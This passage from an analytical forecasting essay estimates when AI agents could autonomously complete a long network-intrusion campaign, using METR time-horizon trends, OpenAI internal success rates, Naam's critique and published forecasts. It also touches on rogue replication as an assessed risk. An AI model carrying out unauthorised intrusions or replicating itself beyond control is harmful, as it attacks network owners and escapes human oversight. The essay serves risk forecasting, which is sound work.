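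A forecaster therefore has to extrapolate to 98.9% reliability from a curve fitted to less reliable performance. With a constant hazard rate, an agent needs a 50% horizon of 480 hours to be that reliable on an eight-hour link. It needs about 690 hours under the rough rule and about 7,400 hours under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. The forecast dates for these horizons are December 2027, February 2028 and February 2029, so the choice of curve moves the forecast by 14 months, nearly as much as the quality of checking does.

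Retries make the choice of curve less important. With three attempts and perfect checks, an agent needs a horizon of 22, 27 or 42 hours, depending on the curve, and the forecast dates differ by less than four months. The 77% success rate this requires is also close to the 80% level at which METR reports horizons. But METR warns that its 80% horizons aren't fully independent of its 50% horizons, because it fits only two parameters per model. An agent that improves on the hardest tasks can even have a shorter 80% horizon as a result.

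### OpenAI's own research work

A benchmark horizon may also be the wrong starting point. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks expected to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

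OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finished their tasks without anyone stepping in. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

The rough rule converts these rates into horizons, using the geometric middle of each band (2.8 and 5.7 hours). Both March rates give a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the October rates give 2.4 and 3.0 hours. Both October horizons are less than a tenth of the 40 hours assumed for the campaign, but the growth looks similar, since horizons would have doubled every 3.8 to 4.6 months.

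If the forecast starts from a three-hour horizon instead of a 40-hour one, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the one-task date moves from December 2027 to January 2029. The date for the chain with perfect checks moves from August 2026 to September 2027. Every date in the table moves by about 13 months, regardless of the forecaster's later choices, because going from three hours to 40 hours takes 3.7 doublings.

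The three-hour figure has limitations. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the year, so the rise could reflect better agents, better decisions about what to delegate, or both. A researcher may also step in because a short answer saves time, even though the agent would have succeeded alone. Still, success without intervention is the right thing to measure for a scenario in which nobody helps the agent, and in this respect it is much closer to the conditions of an intrusion than most benchmarks are.

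OpenAI's average also hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained model. If every link in the campaign were like the training-run checks, an agent with three attempts at each link and a perfect way to check each attempt would have a 57% chance of completing all sixty. If five of the links were instead like the inference coding tasks, its chance would be 4%. A forecaster who knew only the average success rate across links would miss most of that difference.

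### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

The size of the gap between benchmarks and real work is disputed. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of tasks AI systems can complete in practice. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, which favours clear-cut work over the messy work that takes up a researcher's day.

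Naam compares horizons at 80% success. The benchmark horizons are converted into METR's hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the same models, these horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the original *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, the corresponding ratios are 111 and 114. Naam's estimate for the strongest model on 1 September is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central internal estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

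Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. However, the success rates for two-to-eight-hour tasks give a doubling time close to METR's. Those rates cover March to October and are much nearer to 50%, so both results could be right if agents are improving at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on easy ones.

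A 33-fold gap is worth five doublings. If it applied to intrusions, the one-task date would move back 18 months, to June 2029.

Naam answers three objections, one of which is that the ECI may not be the best measure. The index isn't measured in human time, so converting it into hours adds a second estimate to the first. That makes the exact ratio doubtful, but the conversion would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to remove the gap.

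Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which outsiders can't easily check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to The Rundown AI's summary, the published part includes an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmarks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). A lead at Anthropic could let some agent complete the campaign sooner, but it wouldn't explain why OpenAI's and Google's models do so much worse on internal work than their own benchmark scores suggest.

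The objection about impossible tasks seems most serious for a comparison at 80%. Researchers sometimes delegate work that can't succeed, perhaps because the necessary data don't exist. If one delegated task in five were like that, no agent could score above 80%, and every agent's 80% horizon would be zero. The 50% horizon is less sensitive. Removing one impossible task in five from OpenAI's October figures raises the implied 50% horizon from about three hours to about four, which is a tenth of 40 hours.

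Whether a forecaster should remove the impossible tasks depends on whether the aim is to measure an agent's skill or to predict whether a campaign will succeed. Failing these tasks is little evidence about skill, but a real intruder will face impossible tasks too. Some networks have no usable flaw where the plan requires one, and a campaign that depends on such a flaw will fail there.

The 33-fold ratio may also exaggerate the gap, because it divides by a 12-minute horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty on METR's suite hardly changes between two and 30 minutes, so a small difference in success rate in that range can produce a large difference in horizon. OpenAI's internal tasks may behave similarly. The comparison at a 50% success rate, 40 hours against three, is a better basis for forecasting the campaign.

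By contrast, the Redwood Research post estimated that agents' horizons on easily checked software projects were about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. That factor would give the 40-hour agent a horizon of 800 hours, and the one-task date would already have passed. So the same agent might have a horizon of three hours on one kind of work and 800 on another, a difference of about eight doublings, or 29 months. Before choosing a count, a forecaster has to decide which kind of work the intrusion most resembles, and breaking into a live network with defenders is very different from an easily checked software project.

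### Errors in the human times

Another source of error in the horizons is uncertainty about how long each task takes a human. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, published on 29 November 2026, accounted for the small number of people who tried each task, their failed attempts, and the tasks whose length someone had only estimated. This widened the confidence intervals around agents' horizons by 14%.

A systematic error would shift the date more. The possible 2.3-fold error in horizons, mentioned earlier, would move the one-task date by just over four months in either direction, so it could fall anywhere from August 2027 to April 2028. Counting failed human attempts would make the date one to two months earlier, and a 10% error in the doubling time would shift it by another 1.3 months at most.

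ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias without more data from METR. If better experts worked on the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong. Faults in the analysis matter less. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in early 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, which would delay the campaign by about five weeks.

These errors affect the date only if the 480-hour estimate doesn't share them. If METR's experts and the forecaster's were both twice as slow as typical professionals, the errors would cancel. An estimate from a veteran who already knew the network is more worrying. If METR's experts would take five to 18 times as long as the veteran, as its contractors did compared with the maintainers of its code, the one-task date would be eight to 15 months later. Asking who would need 480 hours could therefore improve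 a forecast about as much as settling whether those hours are one task or a chain of short ones.

### Which count published forecasts use

Kwa and colleagues effectively treated a month of work, or 167 hours, as one task when they extrapolated to it. Their long-run trend, with a doubling every six or seven months, reached 167 hours in 2030, a date METR still stood by in January 2026. If agents started from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubled that every 3.6 months, they would reach 167 hours in July 2027. Both forecasts count the month as one task, so the difference of more than two years comes from the faster trend.

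Jurkovic's forecast of a catastrophe also counted the operation as one task, with a lower bound of 2,000 hours. On the November figures, agents would reach that length in July 2028. The commenter who preferred the longest stretch guessed that a reliable one-month horizon would be enough. If "reliable" means a 50% success rate, agents would again reach one month in July 2027, a year before Jurkovic's lower bound. Requiring an 80% success rate adds two doublings under the rough rule, which moves the date to February 2028.

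Cotra discusses the counting problem more openly than most forecasters. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, she thought it would exceed 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 could by then at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She measured these horizons in hours of one person's work, but doubted that the unit would mean much beyond a few weeks of work.

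Her possible threshold for projects of any size was the ability to do 80-hour tasks consistently. On the trend, AI reaches a 50% success rate on such tasks in March 2027. Under the rough rule, it reaches 80%, which is closer to "consistently", in October 2027. That is only two months before the one-task date for the campaign, so requiring 80% removes most of the difference that splitting the work makes to the forecast.

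Risk assessments can avoid the choice by leaving the length of the dangerous task unstated, as METR did for rogue replication when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That omission was easy to defend when the model's measured time horizon was under three hours. With a horizon of 40 hours, an assessor would have to say whether replication is one task of several hundred hours or a series of shorter ones that an agent can check and repeat.

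In forecasts that look further ahead, assumptions about the trend can matter more than all of this. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a model that forecasts when AI systems will be able to automate coding. METR notes that a single parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the arrival of the first such system from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for setting this parameter. One argument for easier doublings is that a general AI system could do tasks of any length, so horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially.

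If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the one-task date for the 480-hour campaign would move only from December to October 2027, because the campaign is less than four doublings away. The effect would be much larger over a longer period. The doubling times would be 3.6 months, then 3.24, then 2.92 and so on, and all of them together would add up to only 36 months. By November 2029, the projected horizon would be longer than any task, even one lasting a century, so the forecast would no longer depend on whether a campaign was counted as one task or many.
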